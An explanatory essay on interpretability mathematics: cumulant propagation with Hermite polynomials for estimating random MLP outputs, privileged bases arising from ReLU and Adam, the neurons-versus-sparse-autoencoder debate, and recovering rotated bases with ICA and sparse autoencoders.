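Splitting ReLU into an odd part and an even part, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, explains the difference. The odd part, z/2, contributes μ/2 to the average, which is 0 for centered inputs and 0.25 for μ = 0.5. The even part, |z|/2, contributes 0.399 for centered inputs and 0.448 for μ = 0.5. Centering therefore removes the odd part's contribution, but the even part's average is positive whatever the input mean.

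In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested a method for deriving the average outputs of MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers). They mostly used ReLU networks with random weights and no biases. They also wanted to test tanh networks, but without biases, symmetry would have made every output average 0, and the test would have been uninformative. They therefore gave the tanh networks random biases, with variance 0.111, in every layer after the first.

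### Default guesses depend on the chosen variables

Most networks have no symmetry that determines their average behavior, and following the exact distribution of the activations through many layers is usually infeasible, so we have to guess at what a derivation leaves out. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study one such guess, which is to assume that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] when nothing is known about how X and Y are related.

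Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so a first guess, treating the two events as independent, is that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². Accounting for known correlations raises this estimate by about 30%. The same guess fails completely for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even. Unlike a proof, such an argument is always open to revision if someone notices another correlation. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes formalizing "explanation" as an argument of this kind.

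The guess can depend on how one writes the function. Christiano and colleagues give a logical circuit with three random input bits, whose last step combines two AND gates that share an input. Treating every gate as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or 0.47, that the circuit outputs 1, but the true probability is 0.25. The circuit outputs 1 only for the inputs (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), so the same function can be written as "z2 is 0, and exactly one of z1 and z3 is 1". Treating these two conditions as independent gives the correct probability, ½ × ½ = 0.25.

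Mere relabeling can matter too. Suppose that arrows with weights connect some points, and the task is to add up the weights of all the round trips that visit every point once, where a trip's weight is the product of its arrows' weights. One can estimate the total from the average weight of the arrows leaving each point, or from the average weight of the arrows entering it. Christiano and colleagues note that the two estimates can even differ in sign. This already happens with three points:

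| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | – | 3 |
| C | −1 | 3 | – |

There are two round trips, and each has weight 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3, so the total is −6. The arrows leaving each point average 1, which gives an estimate of 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2. The arrows entering A, B and C average −1, 2 and 2, which gives an estimate of 2 × (−1) × 2 × 2 = −8. If we reverse every arrow, the total is still −6, but the two estimates swap. So a method that always uses outgoing arrows would give an answer that depends on the convention for which way the arrows point. Christiano and colleagues combine the two estimates by presuming independence once more.

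A guess can also be impossible in one set of variables and sensible in another. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, so that the covariance of any two is the average of their product. Suppose the covariance is 0.9 for X and Y and for Y and Z, but unknown for X and Z. If we presume that X and Z have covariance 0, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. If we instead write X = 0.9Y + U and Z = 0.9Y + V, and presume that the leftovers U and V are uncorrelated, the covariance of X and Z is 0.81 and the average of the square is 0.42. Christiano and colleagues also get 0.81, by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy that fits the known numbers. They know of no efficient way to do this in general when the missing numbers involve more than two variables.

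### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, reduces the guessing by tracking more than averages. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z]). A higher-order cumulant measures the part of a joint relationship that the lower orders don't account for. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

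Christiano and colleagues introduced the method, which treats any untracked cumulant as zero, for circuits made of additions and multiplications. Wu and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. One chooses a highest cumulant order K, starts from the known cumulants of the inputs, and takes two steps per layer.

1. **The linear step.** Multiplying the activations by W and adding b turns their mean μ into Wμ + b and their covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. A table of third-order cumulants gets multiplied by W three times, once for each of its indices, and so on. This step is exact.
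2. **The activation step.** The algorithm writes the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials and uses the coefficients to calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. The exact formula has infinitely many terms for functions like ReLU, so the algorithm keeps only some of them.

At the last layer, the estimate is the mean.

As *Hermite Brings a Laptop* (2026) recalls, the Hermite polynomials come from the powers 1, u, u², u³ and so on, by making each one orthogonal to those before it. Two functions are orthogonal here if their product averages zero when u is a standard Gaussian. The first few are

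H₀ = 1, H₁ = u, H₂ = u² − 1, H₃ = u³ − 3u

For a unit whose pre-activation z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, let u = (z − μ)/σ. The expansion is then

φ(z) = c₀ + c₁σH₁(u) + c₂σ²H₂(u)/2! + c₃σ³H₃(u)/3! + …

where the Hermite coefficient c_k is the average of φ(z)H_k(u) over a Gaussian z, divided by σ^k. So c₀ is the average output and c₁ is the average slope. In general, c_k is the k-th derivative of the average output with respect to μ.

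The coefficients show directly what the activation step costs. If the pre-activations of two units are jointly Gaussian with covariance C, the covariance of their activations is

c₁c₁′C + c₂c₂′C²/2! + c₃c₃′C³/3! + …

with c_k for one unit and c_k′ for the other. In a wide random network, C is typically of order 1/√n for two different units, where n is the width, so the later terms are small. For K = 2, Wu and colleagues keep only the first one.

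The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For a ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian pre-activation, the first term gives a variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. The algorithm therefore calculates these variances separately, by also expanding powers of the activation function. If K is odd, it tracks one extra number from the next order up. When Wu and colleagues left out both corrections, the error no longer shrank as the width grew.

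### Which terms vanish

Even-numbered Hermite polynomials are even functions and odd-numbered ones are odd, so many coefficients vanish when the mean is zero. For example, if φ is odd and k is even, then φ(z)H_k(u) is an odd function, and its average over a distribution symmetric about zero is 0. The even-numbered coefficients of an odd activation function are therefore all zero.

ReLU is z/2 + |z|/2. At mean zero, the first term is a multiple of H₁, which is orthogonal to all the other Hermite polynomials. The second term is even, so it has only even coefficients. So c₁ is ReLU's only nonzero odd coefficient.

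With a nonzero mean, the missing coefficients generally become nonzero. The table gives values for ReLU and for 2Φ(z) − 1, an odd S-shaped curve that is similar to tanh and has exact formulas. The standard deviation is 1 throughout.

| Coefficient | ReLU, mean 0 | ReLU, mean 0.5 | S-curve, mean 0 | S-curve, mean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 0.399 | 0.698 | 0 | 0.276 |
| c₁ | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.564 | 0.530 |
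| c₂ | 0.399 | 0.352 | 0 | −0.133 |
| c₃ | 0 | −0.176 | −0.282 | −0.232 |
| c₄ | −0.399 | −0.264 | 0 | 0.190 |

"Generally" is needed because a coefficient can also be zero when the mean μ is not zero. For example, ReLU's c₅ is (3μ − μ³)p(μ), which is zero at μ = √3 as well as at 0.

For the S-curve, the zeros make the shortened formula much more accurate. When the pre-activations of two units have mean zero and a covariance of 1/16, which is 1/√n for a width of 256, the largest term that the K = 2 algorithm leaves out is 0.016% of the term it keeps, because the C² term is zero. At mean 0.5, it is about 0.2%, twelve times as much.

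Centering helps less with ReLU. At mean zero, the C² term is 2% of the first term. At mean 0.5 it is 0.8%, because the first term is larger. Centering therefore leaves fewer terms to calculate, but it doesn't make the largest neglected term smaller.

Centering the inputs of a ReLU network helps only in the first hidden layer. ReLU's outputs are never negative, so their averages are positive, and the next weight matrix turns them into nonzero means for the next layer's pre-activations. With the random weights that Wu and colleagues used, these means are typically about two thirds of a standard deviation from zero. In a tanh network without biases, every mean is zero at every layer. The benefit therefore extends beyond the first hidden layer only when the inputs are centered and the activation function is symmetric.

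### What a shift can and cannot change

An uncentered coding does not make a network's average output harder to derive. If the first layer's bias compensates for a shift of the inputs, every pre-activation in the first hidden layer stays the same, and so do its distribution, cumulants and Hermite coefficients. Cumulant propagation therefore returns the same estimate. The only extra work is to include the input mean and the bias when calculating the first layer's means.

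The symmetry is harder to notice when inputs are coded as 0/1. For two random 0/1 bits, tanh(x1 + x2 − 1) averages exactly 0, because swapping zeros and ones changes its sign. In +1/−1 coding, the same unit is tanh(−(s1 + s2)/2), which has no bias, so the zero average follows directly from symmetry about zero. Someone who only checked whether a network has biases would miss the symmetry in the 0/1 version.

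It also matters that the method tracks cumulants. Adding a constant to a variable changes its mean but none of its higher cumulants. Raw moments, the averages of X, X², X³ and so on, all change:

| | Standard Gaussian Z | Z + 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the square | 1 | 101 |
| Average of the cube | 0 | 1,030 |
| Average of the fourth power | 3 | 10,603 |
| Second cumulant (variance) | 1 | 1 |
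| Third cumulant | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth cumulant | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that tracks the first two raw moments and sets the third to zero gives the correct third moment for Z but is off by 1,030 for Z + 10. Setting the third cumulant to zero instead gives the correct result for both. The default guess E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] is also safe under shifts, because it is equivalent to setting the covariance to zero. Mixing variables can still cause errors in these guesses, as the example with X, Y and Z showed.

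The output of an activation function can also have an inconvenient zero point. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, is not odd, and its average for centered inputs is ½. But it is a tanh in disguise:

sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2)

A sigmoid unit with outgoing weight a equals a tanh unit with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight all halved, plus a constant a/2 that can go into the next layer's bias. If a network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units without biases, and its inputs are symmetric about zero, its average output is half the sum of the outgoing weights, plus any output bias, because the rest of the output is an odd function of the input and averages to zero.

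With more layers, a network without biases is not always symmetric. The rewriting turns the constants from the first hidden layer into biases of the second, so a deep sigmoid network without biases is generally a tanh network with biases, and its average output need not be a simple constant. Conversely, a sigmoid network whose biases happen to cancel these constants is fully symmetric, even though its sigmoid form has biases.

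Shifting ReLU can't make it an odd function. The graph of an odd function looks the same after a half turn about the origin, and shifting the function only moves the center of that rotation. ReLU is flat on one side and slopes on the other, so its graph has no such center. Centering the hidden units, as Melchior and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the compensating bias leaves the next layer's pre-activations unchanged.

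Whether the numbers in a network are centered on zero is thus a convention. However, the network and its inputs determine how many standard deviations the average pre-activation lies from the center of the S-curve or the kink of the ReLU. A compensated shift or a rescaling of the unit cannot change this distance, which determines which Hermite coefficients vanish.

### Deriving the average against sampling it

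Sampling is hard to beat because its error doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Each run through layers of width n takes on the order of n² operations, so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed while the width grows, the activation functions are polynomials, the inputs are standard Gaussians, and the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The tolerance ε² must be at most of order 1/n², but it must not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The error is averaged over random choices of the weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular network.

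Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, using an average over about 17 billion samples as the true answer. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were around 1,000 times better than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers, they were around 10 to 100 times better. With 8, they did worse than sampling at K = 4, the highest order tested. Tanh networks with biases gave similar results.

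The losses at 8 layers fit a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the error is proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers and n is the width. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking higher orders can make the estimate worse.

Counting arithmetic operations instead of running time also favors the new method. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often run slower than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

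The advantage is clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as many operations as sampling 5,695 inputs. With that many samples, sampling becomes useless for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695 because it usually finds no cases. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

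These networks were all untrained. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would drop them. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track, and that this advice would have to be updated with every training step.

### Where the notation sets the cost

In the theorems, cumulant propagation is faster than sampling by a factor of n, and all of that speedup comes from how the algorithm stores cumulants. The basic version stores them in full tables, and its proven running time is of order n²/ε², the same as for sampling. The faster version stores the highest-order cumulants in factorized form and returns exactly the same estimate.

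Factorizing a matrix can save both storage and computation. If an n × n matrix M is the product uvᵀ of a column and a row, one can store 2n numbers instead of n². The linear step WMWᵀ = (Wu)(Wv)ᵀ then takes two matrix-vector products instead of two matrix-matrix products. The cumulant tables have a more complicated structure, but factorizing them saves work in a similar way. For K = 3 and a width of n = 256, the full table has n³, or about 16.8 million, entries, while the size of the factorized form grows only with n².

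The factorized version's advantage shrinks with depth because its number of operations grows with L², while the basic version's grows only with L. Based on the largest terms in Wu and colleagues' counts for K = 3 and width 256, the factorized version needs roughly a ninth as many operations as the basic one when there are 2 hidden layers, and roughly half as many when there are 12. In deep enough networks, it needs more than the basic version.

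ARC found an efficient algorithm for an earlier problem by changing the basis. The task is to estimate the probability that a random vector x lies in all k half-spaces defined by random unit vectors v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions. The half-space for v_t is the set of points where v_t·x ≥ 0, which is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. Presuming independence gives 2^(−k). For two vectors, the exact answer is (180° − θ)/360°, where θ is the angle between them, so the estimate of 1/4 is right only if they are perpendicular.

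The algorithm in *Competing with sampling* starts with the constant function 1 and multiplies in one half-space at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the best-fitting polynomial of limited degree. It then outputs the exact average of the last polynomial. According to the Alignment Research Center, the hard part was doing this quickly enough to compete with sampling, and they solved it by writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis instead of as sums of ordinary powers.

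Switching from ordinary powers to Hermite polynomials changes only the coordinates. As a lemma in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) states, the Hermite polynomials up to degree p are a basis for all polynomials up to that degree, so both notations can express the same approximations. But the best approximation is much easier to find in the Hermite basis. For example, suppose z is a standard Gaussian and we want to approximate z³ with a polynomial of degree at most 1. In ordinary powers, deleting the cubic term leaves 0, with a mean squared error of 15. In the Hermite basis, z³ is H₃ + 3H₁, and deleting H₃ leaves 3z, with an error of 6, which is the lowest possible. The average of a polynomial is also easy to read off in this basis, since it is the coefficient of H₀.

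The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends these methods to other problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

*Competing with sampling* gives no general solution for half-spaces whose vectors come from a non-isotropic distribution, which favors some directions over others. ARC believes it has solved the case of Gaussian vectors with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, which treats all directions perpendicular to μ alike. It has no method for an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ or for vectors chosen by a learning algorithm.

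A change of coordinates alone doesn't remove the difficulty. If the vectors have mean zero, one can write v_t = Σ^(1/2)u_t, where the vectors u_t favor no direction. But then

v_t·x = u_t·(Σ^(1/2)x)

so the inputs now have covariance Σ, and the uneven distribution has only moved from the half-spaces to the inputs.

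## What happens to readable features when the basis is rotated?

Rotating a layer's coordinates can make its units much harder to read one at a time, even though the layer as a whole carries exactly the same information. Suppose an image network has two hidden units. The first, a, is 1 if the picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and the second, b, does the same for cars. A 45-degree change of basis gives

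u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

| Picture contains | a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| a car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The value of u alone doesn't distinguish a dog from a car, and v is 0 whether the picture contains both or neither. But the new units together determine the old ones, since a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. With different weights, the next layer can therefore calculate the same things from u and v as it did from a and b.

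Experiments on single units also give different results. Setting a to 0 removes the dog and leaves any car unchanged. Setting u to 0 for a picture of a dog is equivalent to setting a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, a combination that no picture produces.

Rotating the basis doesn't always make features harder to read. In the two-bit network f = 2h1 − h2 from the first section, h1 is active only for the input (1,1) and h2 only for (1,0), so their sum h1 + h2 is the first bit, x1, which is arguably easier to describe than either unit. Whether a unit stands for one concept depends on what we count as one concept, so readability alone is a weak reason to prefer a basis. A basis is privileged, whether or not it is readable, if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from its rotations.

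### Where privileged bases come from

The clearest source of a privileged basis is an activation function that acts on each unit separately. For ReLU, the only allowed changes of basis are reorderings and positive rescalings of the units, and Godfrey and colleagues prove that this singles out the coordinate axes. These changes always turn an axis into an axis, but rescaling the first unit by 10 turns the diagonal direction (1, 1) into (10, 1), and other factors give still other directions. Any finite set of directions that all the allowed changes preserve must consist of axes and their negatives, so one can identify ReLU's privileged basis without looking at any weights or data. The theorem doesn't show that the axes mean anything to people.

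Normalization layers can also single out directions in the residual stream by subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, and by multiplying each coordinate by its own gain.

The third possible source is the optimizer. Suppose the loss has slope 3 with respect to one weight and slope 1 with respect to another. Gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam's first step divides each slope by its own size, so it changes both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the slopes become 2.83 and 1.41, and gradient descent takes the same step as before. Adam again changes both coordinates equally, but in the original coordinates this step is (1.41, 0), so only the first weight changes.

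This seems to matter in the residual stream, where no activation function favors any basis. In theory, a single coordinate should be no more likely to carry information than a random direction, yet researchers had found that the coordinates of trained transformers do stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer's separate scaling of each dimension. They confidently ruled out two other explanations, layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

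It is less clear how Adam's scaling leads to features that line up with the coordinates. In an online discussion, Diego Caples explains that gradient descent would not produce such features because it does not favor any direction, and features are exceedingly unlikely to start out aligned by chance. But gradient descent has no mechanism that would remove an existing alignment either, so Caples guesses that the privileged basis would persist if training started with Adam and later switched to gradient descent.

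When a basis is privileged because of Adam rather than ReLU, we can rotate the trained model's residual stream without changing the function the model computes. The special directions then lie diagonal to the coordinate axes. They are still unusual directions in the data, but nothing in the rotated network's architecture distinguishes them. We can't rotate the basis of ReLU units this way without changing the function.

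### Counting readable units

Network dissection counts a network's readable units by checking whether each unit's activations match a concept from a fixed list, using images in which people have labeled those concepts. David Bau and colleagues applied it in 2017 to AlexNet, an early image classifier. According to Godfrey and colleagues, Bau's team compared the units of one layer with random rotations of those units, including partial rotations along the shortest path to the full one. The further they rotated, the fewer readable units they found. Earlier work had suggested otherwise, because many directions that were not single units had also looked meaningful.

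If ReLU is what makes the units special, the drop should disappear in a layer without it. Godfrey and colleagues tested this in three ImageNet classifiers at the residual output, where a block adds its result to its input.

| Network | Activation function at the residual output | Readable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | none | about as many |
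| ConvNeXt | none | more |

The two networks without the activation function also had far fewer readable units in any given basis. Removing ReLU therefore left few readable units for rotation to disrupt, and it did not make the rotated directions as readable as ResNet-50's original units.

This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the activation function causes units to line up with concepts during training. The modified ResNet-50 was trained separately, so it may differ from the original in other ways, and ConvNeXt certainly does. Network dissection also misses units that match concepts missing from its list.

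Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether the rest of a network can adapt to a rotation. They applied a random rotation to one layer and trained the later layers to undo it. The later layers could not, although this would be easy in a network without activation functions. Brown and colleagues contrast this result with the residual stream, where Elhage and colleagues had used a similar procedure and found that transformers can learn rotationally invariant representations.

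The basis matters, but training does not necessarily lead to the same one each time. Brown and colleagues also trained networks from different random starting points and looked for the reordering of units that made each pair agree best. Even in wide networks, the matched units were far from identical, and their correlation stayed nearly constant as width grew. The correlation rose significantly when the networks shared a few frozen early layers.

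Godfrey and colleagues found something similar by joining the early layers of one small image classifier to the later layers of another. When the connecting layer could apply any linear map, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals, at about 91%. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell further, though by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. If the two networks had used the same units in a different order, reordering and rescaling would have been enough. So ReLU determines which directions are special, but much of what those directions represent varies between training runs.

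### Neurons or learned directions?

In a transformer, neurons are the hidden units with activation functions. They are in the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers. For several years, much of the field avoided studying neurons one at a time, even though this seems the obvious approach because the activation function makes them a privileged basis.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping directions. This works if only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to find these directions. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes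 the learned features as an overcomplete basis, meaning that there are more features than neurons. Rotating the neuron basis could not produce that many features, because rotating n axes gives n axes.

#### Small circuits of neurons

Part of the case against neurons depends on which coordinates researchers compared. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the output of the MLP layer, the vector it adds to the residual stream. They instead used the neurons' activations, which the matrix Wout then turns into that output.

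Arora and colleagues tested how many units it takes to reproduce the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". They scored each unit by its estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and replaced the activations of all other units with their averages. A good circuit preserves the preference when all other units are replaced, and removes it when its own units are replaced instead.

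Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function privileges the neuron basis, while the output uses the coordinates of the residual stream, which could have been rotated without changing the function. However, the comparison changes more than the basis, since Wout also maps the activations to a vector with fewer coordinates.

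The choice of basis closed only part of the gap. With integrated gradients as the ranking method, neurons still did somewhat worse than sparse autoencoder features. With a different method, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations around the current input, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and the gap disappeared. So some of the apparent messiness of neurons came from the ranking method.

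Even a small circuit can be hard to read. The method returned 257 neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. But some neurons match their group's label only loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds primarily to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

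#### Are neurons "already clean"?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped find the original examples of superposition and now thinks that researchers, Cammarata included, misread them. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easily interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

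Estimates of neuron interpretability in language models have changed just as much since 2023. At that time, the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

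A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron computes

h = SiLU(g·x)·(p·x)

where g and p are weight vectors and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since p·x can have either sign, so can h. Which sign counts as positive is a convention, because negating both p and the neuron's output vector leaves the function the same. Looking at both poles gives the same pair of descriptions in either version.

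Cammarata's disagreement with superposition is mostly about why seemingly unrelated things share a neuron. If a network groups concepts simply because they rarely interfere, many other groupings would have worked almost as well, and we learn little from the one it has. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new detections from its earlier ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In that case, the neuron's training history explains the grouping, and an analyst who replaces neurons with learned directions loses that history.

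The number of neurons that count as clean depends on how one distinguishes a neuron with one function from a neuron with two, and on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata notes this and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper, rely less on such judgments. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions were good for anything:

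- A model that had only the description could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a deleted neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- Agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds plausible. The first is fairly easy, because random text will usually be about something else. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

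Another way to count a neuron's functions is by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John the Gospel writer. The neuron has two unrelated functions if counted by its inputs, but only one if counted by its output, which makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

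*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares neurons with trained tools. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

#### Objections

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and skepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. That figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because one can identify the main function of most neurons and still have almost no idea how millions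 of them work together to produce an answer.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, goes back to what interpretability is for. Researchers wanted to anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations, so it matters which prompts they use to test whether neurons are readable. A description that fits ordinary text may fail in exactly the cases that motivated the research.

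Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, it would resolve much of the dispute. Neurons would be good units in the MLP layers, where the activation function privileges the neuron basis, but researchers would still need learned directions for the residual stream, which has no basis privileged in this way.

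### Recovering a rotated basis

Suppose we only have u and v from the dog-and-car example and don't know the rotation. Whether we can find a and b again depends on how the data are distributed.

The classic method, independent component analysis (ICA), assumes that the original variables, called sources, are statistically independent. It first centers the data and rescales them so that the variance is 1 in every direction, then searches for the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible.

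For example, suppose s1 and s2 are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a 45-degree rotation, the four possible points are (√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2) and (−√2, 0). The new coordinates have zero covariance, so covariances can't reveal the rotation. But the coordinates are not independent, since one is always 0 when the other isn't.

The fourth cumulant turns this into a search. For a single ±1 variable it is −2. Cumulants of independent variables add up, so in the direction at angle θ, the combination s1·cos θ + s2·sin θ has a fourth cumulant of

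−2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The fourth cumulant is −2 along the original axes and −1 at 45 degrees. We find the sources by looking for the directions in which it is furthest from zero.

This fails with two Gaussian sources, because their fourth and higher cumulants are zero at every angle. The cloud of points is round, so rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged, and no method can tell which axes were the original ones. If only one source is Gaussian, the search can still find the other, and the Gaussian lies along the remaining direction. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that ICA can recover any number of independent sources if at most one of them is Gaussian. If several are Gaussian, the non-Gaussian sources can still be recovered.

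We can still recover Gaussian sources if they have different variances and we know they were only rotated, not stretched. The data then form an elliptical cloud whose axes line up with the sources. Rescaling every direction to variance 1 would remove this information.

Even when ICA works, it leaves the order, sign and scale of the sources undetermined. This matters little for units in a neural network, since activation functions largely allow these changes anyway. A bigger problem is that ICA assumes the sources are independent. Dogs and leashes tend to appear in the same pictures, so ICA might well return a mixture of the two. Ordinary ICA also finds at most as many directions as there are coordinates, which isn't enough if superposition is real.

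### Sparse autoencoders under rotation

Sparse autoencoders replace the assumption of independence with one of sparsity, and they can find more directions than there are coordinates. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a long list h that consists mostly of zeros, and then reconstructs x as a weighted sum of the columns of a matrix D. Each column, in the words of *Methodological disaster zone*, acts as a "candidate feature direction". In a common version,

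h = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

and training minimizes

|x − c − Dh|² + λ·(sum of the entries of h)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second rewards sparsity.

Rotating the activations doesn't affect this objective. If x becomes Rx, we can replace c by Rc, E by ERᵀ and D by RD. The two rotations in ERᵀ(Rx − Rc) cancel, so h is unchanged. The reconstruction error becomes R(x − c − Dh), which has the same length. Every sparse autoencoder for the original activations therefore has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same features in rotated directions.

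The sparsity term selects the directions. In the dog-and-car example, reconstructing a picture of a dog takes one entry of size 1 along the dog direction, but two entries of 0.71 along u and v, or 1.41 in total. For a picture with both a dog and a car, the entries along the dog and car directions total 2, while u alone takes 1.41. If we also allow −v, so that u and −v can reconstruct a car, the dog and car directions give a smaller total across all pictures as long as fewer than about 41% of the pictures with a dog or a car have both. So a sparse autoencoder can find rotated concepts if they rarely occur together, whatever the angle of the rotation.

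If the starting weights are rotated along with the data, training a sparse autoencoder with gradient descent gives an exactly rotated copy at every step. Adam, which is more commonly used, does not, so runs in the original and rotated bases can learn different features even though their objectives have the same minimum. Reusing a random seed gives the same starting numbers in both bases, so the starting weights can also differ relative to the data. Different seeds can lead to different features even without a rotation, so measuring the effect of rotation requires comparing it with this variation.

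Preprocessing can break the equivalence between rotated bases before training starts. For example, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation stretches the data along whichever axes are in use. Dividing all activations by the same number preserves the equivalence.

### The case for coordinate-free interpretability

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the function the network computes, as long as the weights are adjusted to match. A claim about the stream's 512th coordinate therefore can't be a claim about that function. At best, it describes an effect of training with the Adam optimizer. The natural response is to rely only on quantities that don't depend on the coordinates.

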